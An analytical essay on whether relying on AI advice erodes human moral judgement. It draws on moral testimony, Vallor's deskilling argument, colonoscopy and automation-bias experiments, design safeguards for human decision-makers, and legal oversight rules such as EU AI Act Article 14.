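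Understanding something takes more than knowing it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) makes the comparison with a physics student, who may know a formula without understanding why it adds at some point instead of subtracting. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* describes Hills's account, in which moral understanding consists of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. A doctor with these abilities could explain her choice to the other patient's family, and would see that it should change if the patient with pneumonia had refused a ventilator.

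The argument against relying on moral testimony goes roughly like this:

1. A good moral agent does what is right for the reasons that make it right.
2. To do that, she has to grasp those reasons.
3. An adviser's word can tell her that an act is right, but it doesn't give her that grasp.
4. So someone who acts rightly only because an adviser said so falls short of being a good moral agent, even if the adviser is always right.

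The first step resembles Kant's view that people should act from duty and not merely in line with it. Hills also thinks a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" (quoted in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*) rather than someone who merely has access to one.

The third step depends on the kind of advice. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferring to what someone says from a more cooperative kind of testimony, which it argues can produce understanding. A senior doctor who talks a junior one through how to choose between patients is teaching her, while a score on a screen only gives her an answer. An AI that explains itself and answers questions could in principle teach her too. But people often seem to accept the answer without absorbing the reasons, like the cadets who changed their judgement after one recommendation and changed it again after the opposite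 one.

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the doctor should ignore the advice. A blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), accepts that testimony gives at most knowledge, not understanding, but points out that something can be less than ideal without being bad. Ignoring a reliable adviser doesn't produce understanding either. A doctor who ignores the advice and chooses wrongly has neither the right answer nor the reasons for it, while one who follows it can still work out the reasons later. *Moral Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2018) also argues that a person can depend on moral testimony and still be a good moral agent.

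Deferring to someone else's moral judgment may be the responsible thing to do. A doctor who has been awake for 28 hours and has just lost a patient may know that she is in no state to choose between two more patients. Judging for herself would put those patients at risk. If she asks a rested colleague and does what he says, she acts for a moral reason she understands, which is that her patients deserve a decision from someone fit to make it.

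This defence works better for some advisers than for others. The doctor needs good reason to think the adviser will judge this moral question better than she will. She may have it for a colleague she has known for years, or for a policy the hospital agreed on without time pressure. She rarely has it for an AI, because its record on factual questions doesn't show how well it weighs one patient's claim against another's. She also has to notice that she is impaired, which stress may make harder. The experiments on stress and moral dilemmas found that stress changed some people's answers, but didn't show that it made them worse. So stress gives her a good reason to accept help with the facts, but a much weaker one to accept an AI's moral recommendation.

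She also needs some moral understanding of her own to choose a good adviser and to recognise a terrible answer. She can rely on that understanding for one bad night, but she may lose it if she defers for years.

### Vallor's argument

The idea of deskilling comes from the sociology of work, where a standard example is the machinist whose skills lost their value when factories bought automated tools. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argues that something similar could happen to soldiers' moral judgement. Applied to AI advice, her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

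1. Moral judgement is a skill.
2. People need practice to acquire and keep a skill.
3. AI advice removes the practice.
4. So people who rely on AI advice will get worse at moral judgement.

Vallor was mostly concerned with weapons that select and attack targets themselves. A recent restatement of the argument, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (Güneysu, 2026), has the same focus. But two of Vallor's examples are closer to advice: an algorithm that ranks members of a terrorist network as targets, and a cyberdefence system that prompts a person to approve each counterattack.

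Following Aristotle, Vallor holds that nobody can be virtuous without skill in moral judgement, but that virtue also requires acting on that skill reliably and for the right reasons. For example, an officer might see clearly that a strike is wrong and approve it anyway to please her commander.

It is hard to say when someone's moral judgement has got worse, because people who disagree about morality will disagree about who judges well. Most skills have a standard, such as the number of games a chess player wins. Some parts of moral judgement are easier to check, such as whether an officer notices the child in the doorway and whether she treats two similar cases alike. The first premise seems safe for these parts, but less certain for weighing one moral reason against another.

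Almost everyone agrees that moral skill needs some practice, but Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, denies that soldiers develop it mainly through war. He quotes a 2015 paper in which Vallor wrote that military virtues can be learned only in real war, not in a classroom or "even in a simulator". Hovd replies that an average modern soldier experiences too little war to form any skill from it, so the skill must build on something the soldier already had. He adds that if only soldiers could acquire the moral knowledge needed to judge war, civilian control of the armed forces would be hard to justify.

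Hovd's main example is one that Vallor also uses. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My, in the My Lai massacre. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and the civilians fleeing them. Hovd thinks Thompson's upbringing had prepared him for this. His family valued integrity and spoke out against racism in Georgia, and he had been a Boy Scout and was active in his church.

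Hovd's general point is convincing, although one biography can't establish where moral skill comes from, and some of the men who did the killing may well have been scouts and churchgoers too. He retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. After villagers in Afghanistan spotted his sniper team, a girl of five or six came towards it with some goats, pretending to herd them while she scouted for the Taliban. This made her a lawful target, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her. They didn't need practice with similar cases to know that it would be wrong.

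Vallor considers a related objection, that soldiers in combat make snap judgements and have no time for moral reflection. She answers that a snap judgement can be an expert one, because people who have practised enough see what to do without working it out. This is a good answer, but it leaves open where they practised. If Hovd is right that they practised mostly at home, a soldier who asks a chatbot how to treat friends and family might lose more moral skill than one who uses a targeting system.

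People get little practice at the most dramatic decisions, with or without an AI. A doctor, for example, might have to choose between two patients for one bed only once every few years. Vallor's argument applies better to people who make many similar decisions, such as bail judges, staff who screen calls about child abuse, and officers who work through target lists.

Vallor expects people who supervise automated weapons to need a much narrower set of skills than people who choose targets themselves. Supervisors may have a fraction of a second to veto an attack, or dozens of drones to watch at once, and she suspects they will have less discretion than air traffic controllers. She also argues that people must make many decisions of a given kind before they can be qualified to overrule one.

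Someone who receives advice still decides, and advice might train her judgement as a good teacher does. Vallor accepts this possibility and suggests that AI could point out morally important features of a battlefield, or show soldiers how well their decisions match their profession's norms. But a teacher usually lets the student try first, explains her mistakes and gradually helps less. An officer who sees the AI's label "militant" before she has looked at the man, and who never finds out whether it was true, gets none of this. She practises approving recommendations, which is a different skill from judging cases.

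**Would the loss matter?** Perhaps moral skill will become unnecessary, as some surgical skill seems to have. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), once worried that younger colleagues trained on keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says they don't need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many of those complications.

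Vallor would object to the loss of moral skill even if machines made decisions as good as people's or better. She compares moral skill to craftsmanship, which many people would be sorry to lose even if factories made equally good furniture, and thinks moral skill matters far more. In practice, people also need moral judgement to tell whether an AI has chosen the wrong patient, whereas surgeons can tell whether a new technique has stopped the bleeding.

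Hovd thinks technology is more likely to cause moral deskilling by changing what an institution can do than by changing the people in it. If 20 people in an army corps can now do the targeting work that once took 2,000, the corps has 1,980 fewer people who might object to a target, however good the judgement of the remaining 20.

### Evidence from other skills

Vallor herself says that whether a technology causes deskilling is an empirical question. The *TWCF Project Description* from Humanising Machine Intelligence, a research programme at the Australian National University, proposes studying whether automating moral decisions reduces moral skill. It assumes that in other areas of life, automating a task reduces people's skill at it. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites a survey of American health-care workers in which 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried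 about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The evidence that relying on AI reduces skill is mixed, and the best-known studies are about finding growths in the bowel.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In late 2021, the centres began using software on some days to mark possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

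This is often cited as evidence of lost skill, but the doctors had kept practising. In the second period they did 648 colonoscopies without the software, only 18 percent fewer than in the first, and another 734 with it. If the software made them worse, lack of practice is unlikely to be the reason. Budzyń and colleagues suspect instead that doctors who are used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review of the study, mentions an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when such software was on.

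The software may also not be the cause. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022. The centres could then take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou thinks the patients probably still differed in other ways. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can affect how many growths they find.

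Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, no better than before it was introduced. In randomised trials, such software has improved detection. Busier doctors or healthier patients could explain both this lack of improvement and the fall in unaided detection. So could less careful inspection, since the software can only mark what the camera captures.

A longer study found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a hospital installed similar software in half of its examination rooms, and researchers followed detection rates from 2021 to 2023 in 4,712 matched patients. In the rooms without the software, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept a high detection rate, and the other doctors' rates didn't change significantly. The researchers suggest in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the good detectors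 may have learned from the software. But the patients weren't perfectly matched. Doctors found cancer in 1.8 percent of those examined without the software and 0.7 percent of those examined with it, a difference the researchers attribute to chance or to factors they hadn't measured. They also say that studies of deskilling differ too much to support firm conclusions.

In both studies, doctors did about half of their later colonoscopies without the software, so neither shows what happens to people who always have it. Both measured noticing, the part of moral skill we can learn most about from such studies. If software does make doctors look less carefully, a targeting system might do the same to an officer watching a video. But the studies can't show whether she would become worse at deciding what to do about a child she saw in it.

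Randomised experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, but over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 1,222 people tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Ten minutes is too short to forget arithmetic, so this looks more like a loss of patience than of skill. Moral judgement also needs patience, since a hard case may take several attempts to think through. The experiments can't show whether the effect would last or grow.

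### Learning a machine's mistakes

People may also retain errors from the advice they receive. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed people images of supposed tissue samples made up of dark and light cells and asked whether each sample showed a fictitious disease. The disease meant having more dark cells than light for half the participants, and more light cells than dark for the rest. Some participants also saw an AI's answers, which were always wrong for samples with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light, and right for all others. The table shows how often people misclassified the 40/60 samples in the second and third experiments.

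| Group | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 2: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its mistake after it was gone, and they carried the mistake over to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In the third experiment, they classified 3.7 out of five of these in line with the AI's error, compared with 2.7 for people who hadn't yet used it. Some of them had probably learned the AI's rule. Vicente and Matute considered whether people just needed time to start looking carefully again, but carelessness alone would not make them lean towards the AI's answer on the new samples.

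This partly supports the objection that advice can teach, but people can also learn errors from it. An officer who has seen hundreds of men marked as militants because of their second-hand phones might keep suspecting such men after the army has fixed the system. In the experiment, participants who started without the AI made few errors at first, but they made as many as anyone else once they could see its answers. About 81 percent of all participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

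However, the participants had learned the task only minutes earlier and had no reason to care about the proportion of dark cells. People have held many of their moral views since childhood and may give them up less easily. The second phase immediately followed the first, so the experiments can't show how long the errors last. The chatbot conversations in Hong Kong changed people's moral ratings for at least two weeks, which suggests that shifts in moral views can sometimes outlast a single session.

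### How to test for moral deskilling

A direct test would have to follow people for much longer. Researchers could recruit trainees for a job with frequent moral decisions, such as screening calls about child abuse, and give them simulated cases every week for a year. One group would see an AI's recommendation before judging each case. Another would judge first, then see the recommendation and the reasons for it. A third would get no advice. Everyone would judge new cases without the AI at the start, after six months and after a year.

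The researchers could score these tests without deciding which moral theory is right. They could measure noticing by putting an important fact deep in the file and seeing who mentions it. They could measure weighing with pairs of cases that differ in one detail. A trainee's answer should depend on whether there is a baby in the house, but not on the family's surname. They could measure acting by having a supervisor press a trainee to close a case that the trainee has said is dangerous.

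Half of the tests should follow a stressful task such as the speech to an unfriendly panel, because a skill that people can use when calm may fail in an emergency. The researchers should test everyone again a month after the AI is removed. Trainees who had used it should recover quickly if they had only stopped paying attention, but they would probably need to relearn the skill if they had lost it.

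The study would need a few hundred people. A common rule of thumb for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups is:

people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If scores for noticing have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the smallest fall that matters is 5 points, each group needs 16 × (15/5)², or 144 people. The three groups together need 432, without allowing for dropouts.

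The final test could also include a disaster unlike anything in the weekly cases. If Hovd is right that people bring most of their moral judgement from ordinary life, the three groups should handle it about equally well.

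## Measures to preserve moral agency, and how well they work

Armies, hospitals and courts will decide how to show people AI advice before a year-long study of moral skill can be finished. Researchers have already tested several ways to keep people using their own judgement when they receive such advice.

Moral agency has four parts: noticing moral reasons, judging by them, acting on the judgement and answering for it. Any of these can fail while the others work. An officer reviewing a strike recommended by an AI may miss a child in the doorway because she is reading the AI's label. She may see the child but defer to the recommendation on whether the strike is worth it. She may judge that the strike is wrong but approve it anyway because refusing requires a superior's signature. Or she may be unable to explain afterwards why she approved it. The table shows which parts each measure is mainly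 meant to protect.

| Measure | What it is meant to protect |
| --- | --- |
| Judging before seeing the advice | Noticing and judging |
| Prompts that force reflection | Judging |
| Warnings about system errors | Noticing |
| Reminders of responsibility | Judging and answering |
| Explanations | Judging and answering |
| Showing competing values | Noticing and judging |
| Training | Noticing and acting |
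| Rules set in advance | Judging (done earlier) and acting |

Most trials measured whether people chose correctly, which is indirect evidence about moral agency because people can choose correctly just by following good AI advice. Most also gave people plenty of time. A four-second limit, like the one cadets and officers faced in one of the Belgian drone experiments, would be a harder test.

### Judging before seeing the advice

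People who see a machine's answer first may use it as a starting point and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Asking them to commit to a judgement beforehand should prevent this. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this on 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In the third case, the supposed AI gave the opposite of the verdict the statements supported.

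Half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, which they could then confirm or change. The others confirmed or changed the AI's assessment before giving their own judgement. The table shows how many were right in the case that the AI got wrong.

| Group | Own judgement | Confirming or changing the AI's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged first | 66% | 43% |
| Saw the AI first | 37% | 34% |

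The gap between 66 and 37 percent shows how much wrong advice can reduce accuracy. It doesn't show that judging first protects the final decision, because the people who scored 66 percent hadn't seen the advice yet. After seeing it, they were right 43 percent of the time, not significantly more often than the other group's 34 percent. By a rough calculation, judging first could have made the final decision anywhere from 7 percentage points less accurate to 25 points more accurate.

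Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended with the AI's answer. Another 32 ended with the right one, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium". The wrong advice seems to have left many people undecided rather than persuaded. An officer who must either fire or hold fire has no middle option, so her choice would depend on what she does when in doubt.

A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine clearer cases, had a similar result. Before seeing the AI's assessment, people who judged first gave ratings closer to the evidence. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, for example, they rated guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among people who had already seen the wrong advice. But after seeing the AI's assessment, 31 percent of those who judged first and 30 percent of the others got all three cases with misleading advice right.

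Agudo and colleagues also describe a more favourable study by Green and Chen, in which people estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they made an estimate before seeing the algorithm's and again afterwards. Judging first may therefore help in some tasks, but it doesn't reliably protect against wrong advice. It also leaves a record of what the person thought before the machine influenced her, which would make it easier for her to answer for the decision.

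Rieger and Manzey's luggage-screening experiments come closest to testing the order of advice under time pressure. When people had 4.5 seconds instead of 9, those with the aid did worse only if the advice came before they inspected the image. So people can inspect an image and then use advice within a few seconds, at least when they are checking an X-ray for a forbidden object. An officer with four seconds would have to watch the video, enter a judgement, read the recommendation and decide again, which leaves about one second for each step.

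The effort needed to accept or reject AI advice matters, as well as the order of the steps. Agudo and colleagues modelled their screen on RisCanvi, a program that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials confirm or modify its estimate, and a second person must approve any modification. Officials disagree with the program only 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Much of that agreement may be sensible, because the 18 percent figure doesn't cover prisoners rated as low risk. But the procedure makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, and requiring the same check for both would remove that incentive to agree.

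Agudo and colleagues suggest reversing the roles, so that a person decides, the AI points out possible mistakes, and another person or a committee settles any disagreement. This would protect the person's judgment better than a "confirm" button does, but it would take at least one more person's time, so it suits decisions about bail better than decisions about an incoming missile.

### Prompts that force reflection

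Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 by asking people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it. As Agudo and colleagues report, people who chose before they saw a wrong AI answer did better, and followed it less, than people who saw the answer first, though both groups still showed some automation bias. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced their over-reliance the most, so hospital staff who can choose their own software may not choose these designs.

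Other prompts make people wait or give a reason. A reason is useful to an inquiry only if it refers to the specifics of the case. Judges in Kentucky could depart from a recommendation by writing the stock phrase "flight risk", and an officer who has to justify 200 approvals a day will soon use stock phrases too.

A forced pause can't fit into a four-second decision, but many short deadlines come from a quota or a long queue rather than an approaching attacker. In those cases, a minimum review time would remove the time pressure, though people would make fewer decisions per hour. Spending five minutes on each of 300 targets a day would take 25 hours of officers' time, or about three officers on eight-hour shifts, which is a small number for an army that can carry out 300 strikes a day.

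### Reminders of error and responsibility

People probably check AI advice more carefully when they expect to answer for the decision. Linda Skitka and colleagues found some support for this in flight simulations around 2000, where making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias.

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had less success with a written reminder. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two and underrated one. Some participants read a warning that similar systems make errors. Others read that the law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would be questioned about their reasons. A control group read only how the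 dashboard worked.

The warning about errors led to more checking. In the first task, warned participants opened 15 pages of detailed information on average, compared with 8 in the control group. In the second, they spent 32 seconds reading interviews with the applicants, compared with 15. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking, according to the software's log of clicks, although people who received it agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.5 out of 5, against 2.6 in the control group). Making people feel more responsible may therefore change how they describe their work more than how they do it.

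Neither the warning nor the responsibility message improved people's choices. Out of five possible correct choices, the warned group averaged 4.4 in both tasks, the responsibility group averaged 4.2 in both, and the control group averaged 4.1 in one and 4.5 in the other. The tasks were easy, so there was little room for improvement. The warned group rated its own decisions 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for the control group. Those ratings partly reflected effort, because the questionnaire asked whether people had considered all the information. But a warning that makes people more confident without making them more accurate could do harm.

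Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability works when people must justify how they decided rather than answer for the result. They also note that participants in any experiment expect someone to evaluate them, so the control group may have felt responsible too. Outside the laboratory, accountability for results could lead people to follow advice to protect themselves from blame. An inquiry into whether the officer opened the file, whatever she then decided, would give her a better incentive.

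The warning does not seem to have made participants take longer. The published averages for the pages below the overview add up to 231 seconds for warned participants and 310 for the control group in the first task, and to 337 and 344 in the second. The warning appears to have changed where people looked rather than how long. That is encouraging for people in a hurry, but participants had up to ten minutes for ten applicants, about a minute each. A general warning also doesn't identify which recommendation is wrong, and an officer with four seconds couldn't search the file to find out.

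### Explanations

An explanation can let people test a recommendation against what they know. For example, if it shows that buying a second-hand phone raised a driver's score, an officer can ask who owned the phone before. But an explanation can also make a system look more competent than it is.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied both possibilities in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people to decide whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The AI's advice was wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had affected the AI's estimate. On average, participants gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one about once and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times.

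Matschak and colleagues found that people who found the AI's reasoning clearer were more likely overall to give up right answers and follow its wrong advice. They also trusted the AI's ability more and held it more responsible for the result, and both were associated with giving up right answers more often. These associations outweighed an opposite tendency: with trust and responsibility held constant, people who found the reasoning clearer gave up right answers less often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency can increase over-reliance.

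The experiment doesn't show that adding explanations had this effect. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but not who found the AI clear. The correlation between seeing explanations and giving up right answers was 0.105, too small to distinguish from chance with 200 people. Participants also answered the questions about clarity, trust and responsibility after the task, so some who had followed the AI may have called it clear and competent to justify themselves.

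People who held the AI more responsible gave up right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.32. This fits the moral-buffering account. The Belgian experiments gave little evidence of such a link, since felt responsibility fell but decisions barely changed. The correlation can't show whether shifting responsibility made people careless or whether they shifted it after following the AI.

Matschak and colleagues recommend several safeguards, including recording the user's first judgement, warning users that an explanation may be imprecise, and reminding them that the final decision is theirs. They didn't test any of these safeguards, and the reminder resembles the one that failed in Kupfer's experiment.

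Participants took more than a minute per car on average. In Haduong and Smith's test with hotel reviews, people who saw explanations accepted more wrong advice and less right advice when they had a 30-second limit. An explanation is useful only to someone who has time to read it and check it against the case. An officer with four seconds might read one highlighted reason, and she would probably have to trust it without checking.

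### Showing competing values

A screen could show an officer the considerations for and against a strike instead of recommending one. For example, it could list a 90 percent chance that the target is a militant, two children in the house, and no sign that he will attack within the hour. The officer would then have to weigh these herself, and she would see the danger to the children, which she could not see from a single score.

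There seem to be no direct trials of such displays on moral decisions, but three experiments tested something similar. In Kupfer and colleagues' study, where no lives were at stake, some participants saw one overall score for each applicant and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The separate ratings didn't improve participants' choices. People who saw them spent 75 seconds longer on the opening screen in the first task and 43 seconds longer in the second, or about four to eight extra seconds for each of the ten applicants.

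In the Belgian radar experiment, a scale showing the risk to allies made cadets feel less responsible but hardly changed their choices. When Wolff's participants saw an AI and a human disagree, their choices depended partly on what each one recommended. This suggests that seeing disagreement keeps people using their own judgment, although the study didn't test whether they judged better.

A display can also mislead through what it omits. The designer chooses to show children but not the man's elderly neighbour. An officer who trusts the list to be complete may stop looking for anything else. The display would then protect the officer's own judgement but make them notice less of the situation. An officer might be able to read two short facts in four seconds, but would hardly have time to weigh them if they conflict.

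### Training

Training takes up time before the decision instead of during it. Kupfer and colleagues describe simulations of industrial process control in which people who encountered the system's errors during training later relied on it less. In one of Skitka's flight simulations, people who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than people who were only prompted to verify it.

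Reducing people's reliance on a system doesn't necessarily make them better at judging when to rely on it. The Australian cadets who noticed wrong labels stopped trusting the labels, so they would have lost the benefit of correct ones too. West Point cadets matched their trust to the evidence better, following a well-tested adviser more than an untested one. Training should therefore teach people where a system fails, not just that it can fail. An officer who knows that a system handles resold phones badly can save her attention for those cases.

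Kupfer and colleagues also suggest planting errors in a working system and telling people when they miss one. This would help officers who never find out whether their approvals were right. For a targeting system, the wrong names would have to be planted only in a simulator, because a missed one could otherwise lead to a real strike.

Because stress seems to shift people towards habit, officers should practise checking recommendations while stressed as well as calm. The trial with emergency doctors found that simulation training reduced a physical sign of stress, but it didn't test how the doctors used AI advice. A trial of simulation training that measured both would be more useful than adding another on-screen reminder.

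Even very good training does not always prevent errors of judgement. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Although his judgement had failed, he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

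Ramos thinks software might have helped by pointing out contradictions between his sources, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision. His account is one man's experience and doesn't test the idea, but it suggests a use for AI that fits the evidence on advice, because a person warned that two sources disagree has a reason to check them again and can still draw her own conclusion.

### Making the moral choice in advance

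If nobody can weigh the reasons in four seconds, someone can weigh them earlier. Suppose an army regards killing a civilian as k times as bad as letting a militant escape, and p is the probability that the man is a militant. Firing carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × k, and holding fire carries p × 1. Firing does less harm only when:

p > k ÷ (k + 1)

The threshold is 90 percent if k is 9 and 99 percent if k is 99. The formula leaves out a lot, including the children in the house, but it shows that a threshold in a targeting system is a moral judgement even when an engineer enters it as a setting. An army that accepts a list on which one name in ten is wrong treats a civilian's death as at most nine times as bad as a missed militant. The names just above the cut-off are probably wrong more often than average, so by accepting those names the army values a civilian's life even less.

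People who set such rules in advance can consult lawyers, test the system and argue with each other. They can decide what happens when time runs out. A rule requiring the system to cancel any strike that nobody has checked would protect civilians if an officer freezes. The same rule would be disastrous for a ship under missile attack, so the rule has to depend on the situation.

Faas and colleagues' drone experiment is the closest test of restrictions under time pressure. People with only one available action made fewer mistakes but felt less responsible for the final crash. An AI imposed the restrictions during the task, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to restrictions that other people had set beforehand. It suggests that restrictions can improve what people do while leaving them little room to use their own judgment.

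A rule should still leave the operator three jobs: checking that the facts fit it, noticing what the people who wrote it didn't foresee, and refusing. The law permitted Paul Scharre's sniper team to shoot a young girl who was scouting for the Taliban, but nobody on the team suggested it. Thresholds should therefore limit what an operator may approve, without requiring her to approve everything above them. Even with only four seconds, she might spot a child and press "refuse" if refusing is as easy as approving.

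People can set a bad rule even when they are calm. A commander who lowers a threshold to get more targets resembles the people in the die-rolling experiments who turned a dial towards profit. If he had to sign the change and state how many more civilians he expected it to kill, he would find it harder to avoid seeing what he had chosen.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on human oversight, but the relevant ones don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system.

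The EU has postponed these rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include parts of policing and criminal justice, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards meant to spell out the requirements aren't ready. The first, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

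In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the law for requiring providers only to enable awareness of automation bias. The way an employer organises work can also cause the bias, and a provider can't control a hospital's staffing or a police force's quotas. The Act does require organisations that use a system to choose competent overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a regulator would find it hard to prove that the bias had occurred, because often nobody knows what the right decision was. A record of each overseer's first judgement would help by showing how often she changed it to match the system's advice, but Article 14 doesn't require one.

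The experiments modestly support the awareness rule. Warnings increased checking in Kupfer's study, and teaching people about automation bias helped in Skitka's, but neither result shows that awareness is enough when time is short. People need the right to override a system in order to act on their own judgement, but officials working with RisCanvi had that right and seldom used it.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Skitka and colleagues found that, in a flight simulation, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals. But those crews decided together. Two people who check separately might catch more errors if neither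 knows the other's conclusion.

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't help the officer who approves strikes. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify how long a review should last. Because the directive governs weapons, it may not cover software that only ranks targets for a person to approve.

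In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) reports continuing disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon and argues for updating the definitions. The question is becoming more urgent because the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that the memo set deadlines for the command two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

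Governments have been negotiating a text on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Drafts have gone beyond asking for awareness of automation bias and included measures to reduce it among operators. But the drafts are not binding, and they concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. An officer with 20 seconds to approve each name on an AI's list would be largely outside their scope, because she formally makes the final decision.
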